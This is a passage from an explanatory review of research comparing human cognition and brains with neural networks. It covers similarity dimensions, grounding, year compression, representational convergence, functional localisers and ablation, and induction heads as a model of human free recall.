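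These dimensions all describe the models' choices and may not exist in their activations. Du and colleagues could check this only on open models. For Llama 3.1, the object similarities implied by its choices correlated at 0.55 with those in its last layer. For Qwen2-VL, a multimodal model, the correlation was 0.38, and its choices resembled people's much more closely than its activations did (0.70 against 0.42). The Qwen activations came from the part of the model that processes images, so its language layers may account for much of the gap. Someone who looked in the wrong layer for a dimension found in the choices could easily miss it.

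### The same choice for different reasons

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, avoided this problem by computing a network's choices from its activations. They used VGG-16, an image classifier, and 24,102 photographs of the same 1,854 objects. For each triplet, they found the two images with the most similar activations in the next-to-last layer and counted the remaining image as the odd one out. Twenty million such choices gave 70 dimensions, and the same method gave 68 for people. A weighted sum of the layer's activations predicted each of the network's dimensions well ($R^2$ above 0.75), so these dimensions are in the layer.

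Two experts then rated each dimension as visual, semantic or mixed, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. People's dimensions were mostly semantic, while far more of VGG-16's were visual or mixed. The other networks tested had the same visual bias, though it was weaker in CLIP, which learned to match images with text.

The most useful result for interpretability is that network dimensions that seemed to match human ones sometimes responded differently to the same photographs. Mahner and colleagues checked VGG-16's dimensions with three standard techniques: heatmaps of the image regions that drive a dimension, generated images that maximise it, and edits to an image's colour, shape or background. All three largely supported the labels people had given the dimensions. The researchers then looked for photographs on which a human dimension and its closest network counterpart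 differed. The network's "animal" dimension was very low for some photographs of animals, and high for cages and mesh. Its "string" dimension also responded to things that weren't string-like.

A researcher who looked only at the top-scoring images would have named the dimension "animal". They also couldn't have told from the overall similarity score, a moderate 0.55, that cages are involved.

Mahner and colleagues also removed dimensions one at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. In a sizable fraction of triplets, people and the network made the same choice because of different dimensions. For instance, both might reject the bus, the person because the other two objects are animals and the network because they are brown and furry.

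### What text leaves out

GPT-3.5's missing colours and shapes fit a broader pattern. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Seven scales were non-sensorimotor, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six concerned the senses, such as how much a person experiences a flower by smelling it, and five concerned action with different parts of the body.

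For each scale, the researchers tested whether each of four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini) agreed with individual people less than people agree with each other. They detected no shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensorimotor scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the motor scales. All six of those sensory and motor comparisons involved GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text.

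Images seem to help most on scales related to vision. The more closely people's ratings linked a scale to vision, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and this relation explains about 70% of the variation between scales. For Gemini and its text-only predecessor PaLM, it explains 26%. The models in each pair differ in much more than their access to images, so this evidence is only suggestive. Xu and colleagues suggest that the match is especially poor on motor scales because people seldom describe bodily movements in writing and because motor knowledge may depend more on having a body.

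The gap persists in newer models. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of a concept, this time with 21 language models, including frontier ones. It found a large and consistent difference in how people and models ground abstract concepts in experience. However, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that models trained only on text form a conceptual structure that predicts human judgements and aligns closely with brain activity. These findings are compatible because text seems to be enough to learn how concepts are broadly organised, including which things are animals and which are food, but not to learn much of what people know through their senses and movements.

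### Numbers and years

The difference between 10 and 20 seems larger to people than the difference between 110 and 120. Under the Weber–Fechner law, perceived size grows with the logarithm of actual size, so the perceived distance between two numbers is $|\log i - \log j|$. With natural logarithms, the distance is 0.69 for 10 and 20, and 0.09 for 110 and 120.

According to *The Other Mind* (Li, Yao and colleagues), Marjieh and colleagues (2025) found the same compression when language models rated the similarity of numbers. They also found that models represent a number partly as a string of characters. As strings, 199 and 200 are far apart because they share no digits. When Li and colleagues tested 12 models themselves, logarithmic distance best predicted most models' ratings of numbers.

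Li and colleagues then asked the models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. If models treated years as ordinary numbers, later years would seem closer together. Instead, most of the larger models compressed years in both directions from roughly the present. The researchers describe this with a distance measured from a reference year $R$:

$$d_{\mathrm{ref}}(i,j) = \bigl|\,\log|R-i| \mp \log|R-j|\,\bigr|$$

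The sign is minus if both years are on the same side of $R$ and plus if they are on opposite sides. With $R$ at 2025, the distance between 2005 and 2015 is 0.69, while the distance between 1605 and 1615 is 0.02.

This formula predicted most models' ratings better than plain logarithmic distance or string distance. The researchers fixed $R$ at 2025 because fitting it gave uninterpretable results. They also looked for the stretch of years where neighbouring years seemed least alike. It fell around 2024 for GPT-4o but around 2010 for the largest Llama model, so "the present" is approximate. The comparison with people is also rather loose, because it uses a general law of perception and not people's ratings of the same years.

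To find out where the compression comes from, Li and colleagues looked at neurons, layers and training data:

- **Neurons.** They gave ten open models the same digits labelled either "Year" or "Number", and selected the MLP neurons that responded much more strongly to "Year" for over 95% of the values. Roughly 1% of neurons qualified, mostly in the middle and late layers. In several models, especially the larger ones, the average activation of the top 1,000 was lowest near one particular year and rose ever more slowly with distance from it. In the best-fitting layer of the largest Qwen model, logarithmic distance from 2025 explained 76% of the variance for past years.
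- **Layers.** They trained linear probes to read each kind of distance from the residual stream. Early layers mostly carried the plain logarithmic distance between the two numbers. Distance relative to 2025 became readable later. In the Llama models the two ended up side by side, while in the Qwen models the plain distance faded in the final layers.
- **Training data.** They took vectors for each year from three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that reflect its meaning. Years in the distant past clustered together, and so did years in the distant future, probably because few texts describe distinct events in, say, 2350 and 2360.

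Li and colleagues interpret this as convergence between people and models at several levels. But their result on training data suggests a simpler explanation for much of it. People write far more about recent years, so a model that learns from their writing has more information to distinguish 2005 from 2015 than 1605 from 1615. That result relies on embedding models, which are themselves neural networks, so it is indirect evidence about the text. The evidence on neurons and layers is correlational, and ablating the year neurons would test whether the ratings depend on them.

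### Do different networks converge?

If networks with different designs end up with the same representations, a person's brain might end up with them too. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that as models grow, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text or images. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality.

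The best-known test in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, a vision model was used to find the ten most similar images, and a language model was used to find the ten captions most similar to its caption. The score was the number of images in the first list whose own captions appeared in the second. More capable language models shared more neighbours with vision models.

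In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) split the activations of many vision networks into over 200,000 dimensions and gave each dimension two scores. Universality is how well other networks' activations predict the dimension, and brain similarity is how well brain scans of eight people looking at the same pictures predict it. They compared networks that differed in starting weights, architecture or training task.

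The results were similar in all three comparisons. Most dimensions were specific to one network and had no counterpart in the brain. A few appeared in nearly every network, and brain activity predicted these best. Hardly any dimensions were both brain-like and specific to a few networks. Untrained networks also shared dimensions because of the statistics of images, but these resembled the brain much less. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its representational similarity to the brain.

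That last result may reflect the similarity measure as much as the brain. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* found that visual cortex spreads information over a huge number of dimensions that are shared across people, and that methods focused on the most prominent dimensions miss most of this information. Lampinen and colleagues' small networks had a similar problem, with one simple feature dominating the score. Ten dimensions may therefore be enough to score well on the measure but too few to describe human vision.

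Since then, two studies have weakened the evidence for convergence between text and images. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more similar. Wide layers inflate CKA, and deep models offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. Their remedy is to shuffle the pairing of images and captions many times, repeat the whole analysis each time, and find the score $\tau$ that only 5% of shuffled runs exceed. The calibrated score is

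$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.375. Both have a calibrated score of 0.20, so the large model does no better after calibration.

With real models, calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

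Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) dispute even that in *Back into Plato's Cave*. With only 1,024 images, an item's nearest neighbours may not be near. A photograph of a car might have other cars as neighbours in both models because the collection contains nothing closer. In a larger collection, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap in neighbours between one vision model and one language model fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 35% to 62%. Agreement between text and images was stable when they counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, which suggests that the two models agree on broad categories.

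The upward trend has also weakened. Among recent language models, those that score better on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer match vision models more closely, although the trend partly continues on tests closer to next-word prediction. Longer captions improve the match, but only up to 100 to 250 words. However, one of Koepke and colleagues' results shows that some agreement extends below the level of categories. On a set of labelled photographs, agreement between text and image models on the ordering of items within a category was 77% to 85% of the level between two vision models, compared with 51% to 58% for the ordering of all items.

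Whether models have "converged" depends heavily on the criterion, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing what two models share by which criteria they meet. For text and images, the safest conclusion is that models share broad categories but much less of the detail. Chen and Bonner's result concerns only vision networks, so these criticisms do little to weaken it.

### Training human similarities into vision models

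In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that how well a vision model matched human similarity judgements depended much more on its training data and objective than on its size and architecture, which had essentially no effect. Models represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects. A linear transformation learned from one set of human judgements substantially improved the match on two others. Such a transformation can only reweight and mix what is already in the activations, so the networks must have contained much of the relevant information but given it the wrong weight.

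Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used human similarity judgements at several levels of abstraction to change vision models' representations. The resulting models better reflected people's perceptual and conceptual organisation. They also did better on a range of machine-learning tasks, on data unlike their training data, and at predicting uncertainty. Human similarity structure is evidently useful to a vision model, but finding it in a model trained to have it is not evidence that people and networks arrive at it independently.

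### What an interpretability researcher can use

Researchers can use the human dimensions as candidate names for features before looking inside a network. This is better than naming a feature after seeing what activates it, because the search can fail. *The Grounding Gap* searched two Gemma 3 models in this way for features related to the senses and movement, internal states, and social life. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It found evidence of such features, although models rely on them differently from people when describing abstract concepts.

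Researchers can choose which of a network's many features to study first by filtering for universal ones, those that recur across models. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared 162 vision models and found that universal dimensions are the easiest for people to interpret. They also predict human similarity judgements and activity in the visual cortex of macaques better than model-specific dimensions do. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* presents a method for extracting shared concepts from several vision models at once and identifying those unique to one model. However, in the comparison of 162 models, model-specific dimensions contributed just as much to each model's overall geometry. Someone trying to explain a mistake peculiar to one model may need the dimensions that the filter removes.

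Human labels are most likely to mislead for the senses and bodily movement, for fine distinctions within a category, and for vision networks that use appearance where people use meaning. VGG-16's "animal" dimension, which also responds to cages, illustrates what philosophers call the disjunction problem. It might represent animals and sometimes respond by mistake, or it might represent "animal or cage". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on covariance, like those behind the Platonic hypothesis, cannot settle such questions, and recommends looking at how a system uses a representation in a task. For example, one could ablate VGG-16's "animal" dimension and see whether the network gets worse at recognising cages as well as animals.

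## Brain findings used to locate units in networks

The exact positions of language areas vary from brain to brain, so neuroscientists find them by *functional localisation* rather than from an anatomical map alone. A person in a scanner reads sentences, such as "The dog chased the cat all day long", and strings of made-up words, such as "lut ree umly lond". Both involve reading letters, but only the sentences have grammar and meaning. The regions that respond more to the sentences, mostly in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere, make up that person's language network.

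Other evidence suggests that the contrast identifies a real functional division in the brain. The language network responds only weakly to arithmetic and music. People with brain damage confined to it have serious trouble with language, but they largely keep the ability to calculate, reason and work out what someone else believes.

### The same contrast in language models

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this contrast to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the residual stream after every layer. A "unit" in their study is one number in the residual stream at one layer, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token has 131,072 units. They ranked the units by how consistently each unit's activation was higher for sentences than for non-words. The top 1% in such a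 model is about 1,300 units.

The researchers then ablated the top units in ten models, from GPT-2 Large to a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and compared the damage with that from ablating the same number of random units. Intact models continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Mistral 7B still did so after losing a random 1% of its units, but after losing the top 1% of its language units it wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

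Ablating as few as 0.125% of the units, or about 160 in the 32-layer example, reduced scores on three benchmarks of grammar and language understanding. The effect size, measured as Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), was 0.8 for language units and 0.1 for random ones. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. Models lost much more of their ability to judge whether a sentence is acceptable than of their ability to draw some kinds of inference.

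On new material, the units and the human language network both responded most to sentences, less to scrambled words or to grammatical nonsense like "the bonter melivered the perlen", and least to scrambled nonsense. Random units showed a different pattern. Small sets of language units also predicted brain activity better than small random sets did, although these prediction scores have the weaknesses already described.

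The comparison with random units shows that the chosen units matter more than average, but not that they matter specifically for language. A model that writes "foxfool" may be damaged in general rather than only in its language ability. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand its input and so can't do any task set in words. By contrast, a person with a damaged language network can still do arithmetic, which is one of the main reasons for regarding the human network as specialised.

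Narrower targets make the test more informative. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) looked for neurons in Llama 3 that matter for particular parts of speech. Ablating the key neurons for adjectives changed the part of speech in 59.2% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random neurons. For nouns, the figures were 22.3% and 4.9%.

### Reasoning and other people's minds

Neuroscientists use similar contrasts to locate two other brain networks. The multiple demand network is active during many kinds of difficult task, and they locate it by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. The theory of mind network is active when people think about what others believe or want, and they locate it by comparing two kinds of story about outdated information. In one kind, the outdated information is a character's belief, such as that her keys are in a drawer after someone has moved them.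 In the other, it is in a physical record, such as a photograph that still shows the keys in the drawer.

AlKhamissi and colleagues tried both contrasts on ten instruction-tuned models, ablating the top 1% of units each time. If a model had a counterpart of the multiple demand network, ablating it should reduce performance more on harder maths problems, but this effect was clear in only three models. Four of the ten showed evidence of units specialised for theory of mind.

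The models were fairly small, so the researchers suggested that specialisation might be clearer in larger ones. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models and 5 models that also take images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. As a control, it also ablated the units with the lowest activation for the task. Ablating the top units did no significantly greater damage than ablating random or low-activation ones on any of six benchmarks. On a maths benchmark, ablating the low-activation units did significantly more damage. Units chosen with arithmetic even mattered more for questions about beliefs than units chosen with stories about beliefs.

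These results are stronger evidence against the method than against the idea that models have specialised units. The arithmetic problems used only addition and subtraction, and there were only ten stories of each kind. Ten stories are enough to find the theory of mind network in a brain, but a brain scan measures blocks of tissue containing many neurons, and the brain's networks are already well established. In a model with over 100,000 separate units, some units will respond more to one kind of story by chance when there are only ten of each.

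Contrasts also share a more basic problem with probes, which is that a unit can respond differently to two kinds of input without affecting the network's answer.

### Choosing units by their effect on the answer

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* uses neuroscience to group the tasks, but not to choose the units. The study covers 46 tasks in four domains that depend on different brain networks: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers gave every MLP neuron a score for its effect on the answer:

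$$\text{score}_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}) \times \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activation on each problem, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how strongly the model favours the original answer over the alternative. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 for 86 + 15 and 0.5 for 86 + 16, and raising it by 1 would raise $\mathcal{L}$ by about 0.1, its score is 0.15. A neuron scores zero if it responds to the change but doesn't affect the answer. This method, called attribution patching, approximates the effect of patching each neuron separately but takes far less computation.

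In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, the top 0.1% of neurons overlapped by 12.9% on average for two tasks in the same domain, and by 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Clustering the tasks by overlap largely recovered the four domains. The researchers then ablated the top neurons for one task and tested the model on the others:

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in that domain | Loss of accuracy in other domains |
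|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is much better evidence of specialisation than a comparison with random neurons, because removing each set of neurons mainly harms performance in its own domain. The language result also looks more like human brain damage, since models without the language neurons made grammatical errors but could largely still reason. It probably differs from AlKhamissi and colleagues' result because the tasks here test specific points of grammar and word meaning, while the contrast between sentences and non-words selects any unit involved in processing meaningful text.

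Shared vocabulary could explain some of the overlap between tasks in the same domain, since social problems mention people and feelings, and physical ones mention objects and materials. The researchers controlled for similarity between prompts and found that it did not fully explain the overlap. They also tested GPT-2, which represents the meanings of such words but can't do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. However, GPT-2 is also far smaller and older than the other models, which may have contributed to the difference.

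The evidence that the models' specialisation matches the brain's is weaker than the evidence for the specialisation itself. Many of the 46 tasks have never been used in a brain scanner, and the researchers assigned them to networks based on what is generally known about each network. Scanning people as they do the tasks would test those assignments. Researchers could also use the models to predict scan results. For example, a new task whose model neurons overlap with those for arithmetic should activate the multiple demand network in people.

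### Models with built-in specialists

Engineers can also build specialisation into a network. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) divided each layer of a language model into four modules called experts, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. They first trained the experts on a small set of examples chosen to make each module specialise. They then trained a router, which assigns each token to an expert, and finally trained the whole model on a large general dataset.

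The experts remained specialised after this last stage. Removing the logic expert caused large drops on maths benchmarks, while removing the social expert slightly improved scores on them. Users can also steer the model by favouring one expert over another. The model matched or outperformed comparable models on reasoning benchmarks, so the modular design did not obviously hurt its performance.

Such a model is useful for testing the localisers because the researchers know roughly where the right units should be, though it can't show that specialisation arises by itself. Contrasting sentences with non-words picked out units in the language expert, and contrasting hard with easy arithmetic mainly picked out units in the logic expert. The belief stories failed to pick out the social expert. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this to the small number of stories. This failure makes it more likely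 that the stories were also part of the problem in ordinary models.

Many large models already contain experts, which developers usually add to save computation. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested whether these experts also specialise by subject, using ablations in Command A+, a model with 128 experts, and an analysis chosen in advance. Most of the apparent modularity disappeared under these tests.

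### Attention heads and language regions

Brain scans can also suggest what individual attention heads do. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* (Kumar, Sumers et al., 2024) used scans of 63 people listening to stories. The researchers gave the transcripts to BERT, a 2018 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Most earlier studies had predicted brain activity from the residual stream, but this one used what each head adds to the stream, to isolate the information that comes from other words.

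The heads' combined outputs predicted activity in language regions about as well as the residual stream did. In most regions, they did better than labels for parts of speech and grammatical relations. The researchers then measured how much the prediction for each small patch of cortex relied on each of the 144 heads. Two dimensions accounted for 92% of the variation in this reliance between patches.

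One of these dimensions had a correlation of 0.65 with look-back distance, which is how far back in the text a head attends. Patches in the prefrontal cortex and the left anterior temporal lobe relied more on heads that attend far back, in some cases several sentences. To check that this depended on how BERT divides work among its heads, the researchers shuffled the outputs between heads in the same layer. The first two dimensions then accounted for only 17% of the variation, and no dimension had a correlation above 0.26 with look-back distance.

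The results for grammar were less consistent. Heads that carried information about direct objects also tended to predict activity in the angular gyrus, a region towards the back of the brain. In two regions of the medial prefrontal cortex, the heads as a whole predicted activity, but how much grammatical information a head carried had almost no relation to how well it predicted that activity. The model and these regions may both carry information about meaning or the wider story.

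The study avoided some of the usual faults of brain scores by testing on held-out segments of each story and controlling for the rate of words and speech sounds. But the link with look-back distance could partly reflect timing. The output of a head that draws on several sentences probably changes slowly, so it would predict any brain region whose activity also changes slowly, even if the two compute different things. Ablation could be a better test. If the heads with long look-back distances do something like what the prefrontal cortex does, ablating them should impair the model's ability to follow the story but leave its handling of grammar within a sentence mostly intact.

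A more recent study, *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), also goes beyond comparing representations by relating brain activity to explanations of what language models do.

### A feature found first in a network

In vision, at least one discovery may have gone the other way, from a network to a brain. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each responds when one side of a small area of the image has fine detail (high spatial frequency) and the other is smooth or blurred (low spatial frequency). For example, a hummingbird's head feathers against an out-of-focus background would activate one. The researchers had not expected to find such neurons.

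The earlier neurons that feed into the detectors fall into two groups, one for fine textures and one for smooth textures. On one side of each detector, one group excites it and the other inhibits it, and on the other side the roles are reversed. The next layer uses the detectors mainly to find boundaries between objects. Similar detectors appear in three other networks with different designs, always about 30% of the way through the layers.

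Five years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, reported something similar in mice. They recorded thousands of neurons while mice looked at 5,100 photographs, and trained a network to predict each neuron's responses. They used this "digital twin" to generate 20 images per neuron that differed as much as possible but were all predicted to excite it strongly. When they showed the images to the same mice, the neurons responded 75% as strongly as they did to their single best image, close to the predicted 85%.

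Many of the neurons divided their part of the visual field in two. One side responded to a fixed pattern, and the other responded to almost any sample of a particular texture. In about 77% of neurons, the texture side preferred finer detail. Blanking out the fixed side of a neuron's best image reduced its response to 74%, and blanking out the texture side reduced it to 33%.

The network discovery came first. The detectors were public by January 2021, and *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2022) gave an early report of the mouse work at a conference the following year. However, the mouse study did not test a prediction from the network. Its method was designed to find whatever the neurons respond to, and the researchers point out the resemblance only in their discussion, where they say the two kinds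 of cell may share a common feature.

The resemblance is also incomplete. InceptionV1 treats the two sides almost symmetrically, using general detectors for fine and smooth textures, whereas the mouse neurons tolerate changes on one side but need a particular pattern on the other. The evidence that the mouse neurons prefer object boundaries comes largely from the digital twin, which is an artificial network. We also don't know whether the mouse brain builds these cells by combining detectors for fine and smooth textures, as InceptionV1 does. The two systems seem to represent similar information, but there is no evidence yet that they use the same algorithm. Researchers could compare them directly by showing both the same images and checking whether the same changes reduce their responses.

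### Concept cells and grid cells

In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues reported on single neurons in the medial temporal lobes of epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. One neuron responded to photographs of the actor Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. Neuroscientists now call such neurons concept cells. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI described similar "multimodal neurons" in CLIP, including one that responded to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider".

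Both kinds of neuron respond to a subject across very different images, including images of text. But CLIP learned to match images with text, so it is less surprising that pictures and words activate the same neuron. The medial temporal lobe is essential for forming memories, and concept cells can become active when a person merely recalls someone. CLIP has no memory of earlier images, so its neurons can't be helping to form or recall memories. CLIP also gives written words too much weight. When the researchers stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, the model classified the apple as an iPod, a mistake people wouldn't make.

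Grid cells show how a resemblance between brains and networks can mislead. Each grid cell in a rat's entorhinal cortex is active when the rat is at any of many places that form a triangular grid across the floor. *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018) reported similar units in networks trained to keep track of their location. Nobody had trained the networks to form grids, so it seemed that brains have grid cells because any system that learns to navigate would develop them.

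Schaeffer and colleagues (2022) showed that the result depended on particular design choices. If a network can learn the task without grid cells, the task alone doesn't explain them. Researchers who know what the brain looks like may also unintentionally keep adjusting a network until it looks the same, in which case the resemblance reflects their choices as well as the task. Theorists are still working out what grid cells are for, as the title of a recent review, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), suggests.

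Researchers can guard against this by reporting how often a feature appears across network designs, including those that lack it. High-low frequency detectors do fairly well by this standard, since researchers have found them in several networks built only to classify images.

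## Memory retrieval in people and in attention heads

In a free-recall experiment, people study a list of words one at a time and then say as many as they can in any order. They remember the first and last words best. Someone who has just recalled "river" is likely to recall one of its neighbours in the list next, and more likely the word after it than the word before. Psychologists call these tendencies contiguity and forward asymmetry. They measure both with a curve that gives the probability of each *lag*, the number of positions forward or back in the list from one recalled word to the next.

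In the interview with Carroll, Sripada says that language models show all four effects with lists of words in their prompts. Sripada adds that psychologists know some of the mechanisms behind these effects, so finding the effects in models suggests that models have similar mechanisms. Researchers can check this inference because there is an explicit model of how people retrieve memories, and interpretability researchers have found attention heads that do something comparable.

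### How one word brings back another

In the context maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), which Polyn, Norman and Kahana published in 2009, people link each word to a slowly changing mental context. Each new word changes the context a little:

$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta\, t_i^{\mathrm{IN}}$$

Here $t_i$ is a vector that represents the context after word $i$, and $t_i^{\mathrm{IN}}$ is what that word contributes. The parameter $\beta$ sets the weight of the new word, and $\rho$ shrinks the old context to keep the vector's length constant. If $\beta$ is 0.6, $\rho$ is 0.8, so the context is a blend of recent words in which each earlier word's contribution shrinks by a fifth at each step.

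During study, the model links each word to the context just before it. Recall then takes three steps:

1. The word just recalled brings back a mixture of itself and the context that preceded it in the list.
2. This mixture updates the current context.
3. The model compares the current context with the one linked to each studied word. The closer the match, the more likely the word is to come next.

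Suppose a person has studied "dog, lamp, river, spoon, cloud" and has just recalled "river". With $\beta$ at 0.6, and ignoring context left over from earlier recalls, the matches are:

| What "river" brings back | dog | lamp | spoon | cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "River" itself | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| The context just before "river" | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| An equal mixture of the two | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

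The old context favours close neighbours on both sides equally, which produces contiguity. "River" entered the context only after the person studied it, so "river" favours only later words, which produces the forward asymmetry. The model also explains why people remember the last words well, since the context at the start of recall is most similar to the context in which those words were studied. It needs a further assumption to explain why people also remember the first words well.

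### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in 2021, in research on small transformers that was unrelated to free recall. In the sequence "light cat table water light cat", an induction head at the second "cat" attends to "table", the token that followed the first "cat", and raises the probability that "table" comes next. This works even for random sequences the model has never seen.

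A single head can't do this, because nothing about the word "table" indicates that it followed "cat". Two heads in different layers have to work together, and researchers know of two ways they can do so.

In *K-composition*, the earlier head adds a copy of the previous token to each position, so the first "table" also carries a copy of "cat". At the second "cat", the later head's query is "cat", which matches the key at the first "table", so the head copies "table".

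In *Q-composition*, at the second "cat", the earlier head matches the first "cat" and copies its position, 2. The later head turns this into a query for position 3 and copies the token there, "table".

### Induction heads as a model of recall

Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, showed that CMR can be rewritten as a pair of attention heads that closely resembles Q-composition:

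| Step | Q-composition | CMR |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The second "cat" | The recalled word "cat" |
| Retrieve where it occurred | The earlier head copies the position of the first "cat" | "Cat" brings back the context that preceded it in the list |
| Move forward | The later head's weights turn position 2 into position 3 | Adding "cat" to that context makes it resemble the one linked to "table" |
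| Retrieve what came next | The later head copies "table" | The context brings back "table" |

The correspondence is partly exact. CMR stores its links in a matrix by adding up $t_{i-1} f_i^\top$ for every studied word, where $f_i$ is the vector for word $i$. Looking up a recalled word $f_k$ in this matrix gives

$$\Bigl(\sum_i t_{i-1} f_i^\top\Bigr) f_k = \sum_i (f_i \cdot f_k)\, t_{i-1}$$

The right-hand side is an attention head, with $f_k$ as the query, each $f_i$ as a key and each $t_{i-1}$ as the content to copy. One difference is that CMR uses the matches as they are, while transformers usually put them through a softmax, which makes them sum to 1 and exaggerates the differences between them.

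CMR's context also differs from a transformer's record of position. The context changes with every word and depends on what the words were, while Q-composition in its simple form needs only a label for each position. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that deep transformers might build up something like CMR's context in the residual stream, but they have not tested this.

To test whether real attention heads behave like CMR, researchers gave language models a random sequence of 100 common words twice, with the first copy standing for study and the second for recall. For each head, they averaged the attention scores at each lag from five words back to five words ahead, then fitted CMR to the resulting curve and measured the remaining error. For the 20 strongest induction heads across 12 models, the error averaged 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of parameters. The heads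 that CMR fitted well were mostly in the middle and late layers.

These fits are weaker evidence than they look. The curves use attention scores from before the softmax. After the softmax, the clearest induction head in GPT-2 small attended mostly to the one correct token, so the human-like spread over neighbours may have little effect on what the head copies. K-composition and Q-composition can also produce the same attention pattern, so a good fit doesn't show that a head uses the one that resembles CMR. CMR also fitted some heads that aren't induction heads, including one that attends to the earlier copy of the current token. Ji-An and colleagues take this to mean that CMR describes a wider class of heads, but it could also mean that CMR is flexible enough to fit many shapes of curve.

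They followed the heads through training in Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies along the way. The fitted $\beta$ rose early on, while the models were quickly improving at repeated sequences, and ended up in a range similar to the values for people. A higher $\beta$ means stronger clustering and a stronger forward bias, and people who recall more words show both. However, free recall doesn't require any particular word to come next, while in a repeated sequence the next word is always the right answer, so training should sharpen the forward bias whether or not the model's memory is otherwise like ours.

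Finally, they ablated the 10% of heads that fitted CMR best and tested the models on ordinary web text. They measured *in-context learning*, which is how much a model benefits from the text it has already read, by comparing how well it predicted the 500th token with how well it predicted the 50th. In most models, ablating these heads reduced in-context learning more than ablating random heads did. The effect was particularly clear in GPT-2 and Qwen-7B.

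The heads evidently matter, but earlier work had already linked induction heads to in-context learning, so we would expect this result even if their resemblance to human memory were irrelevant. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that some other property of the heads could be responsible. A sharper test would compare heads that are equally good at induction but differ in how well they fit CMR.

CMR therefore described a component that interpretability researchers had already found, but it gave them a reason to measure attention to the neighbours of the correct token, which the usual score for induction heads does not measure.

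The behavioural match is also incomplete. Older information can disrupt memory for newer information (*proactive* interference), and newer information can disrupt memory for older information (*retroactive* interference). Retroactive interference typically dominates in people, but *Transformers remember first, forget last* (2026) found that proactive interference dominates in language models, which retained early information at the expense of recent information. Larger models resisted retroactive interference better, but size made no significant difference to proactive interference.

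### Copying words and copying meanings

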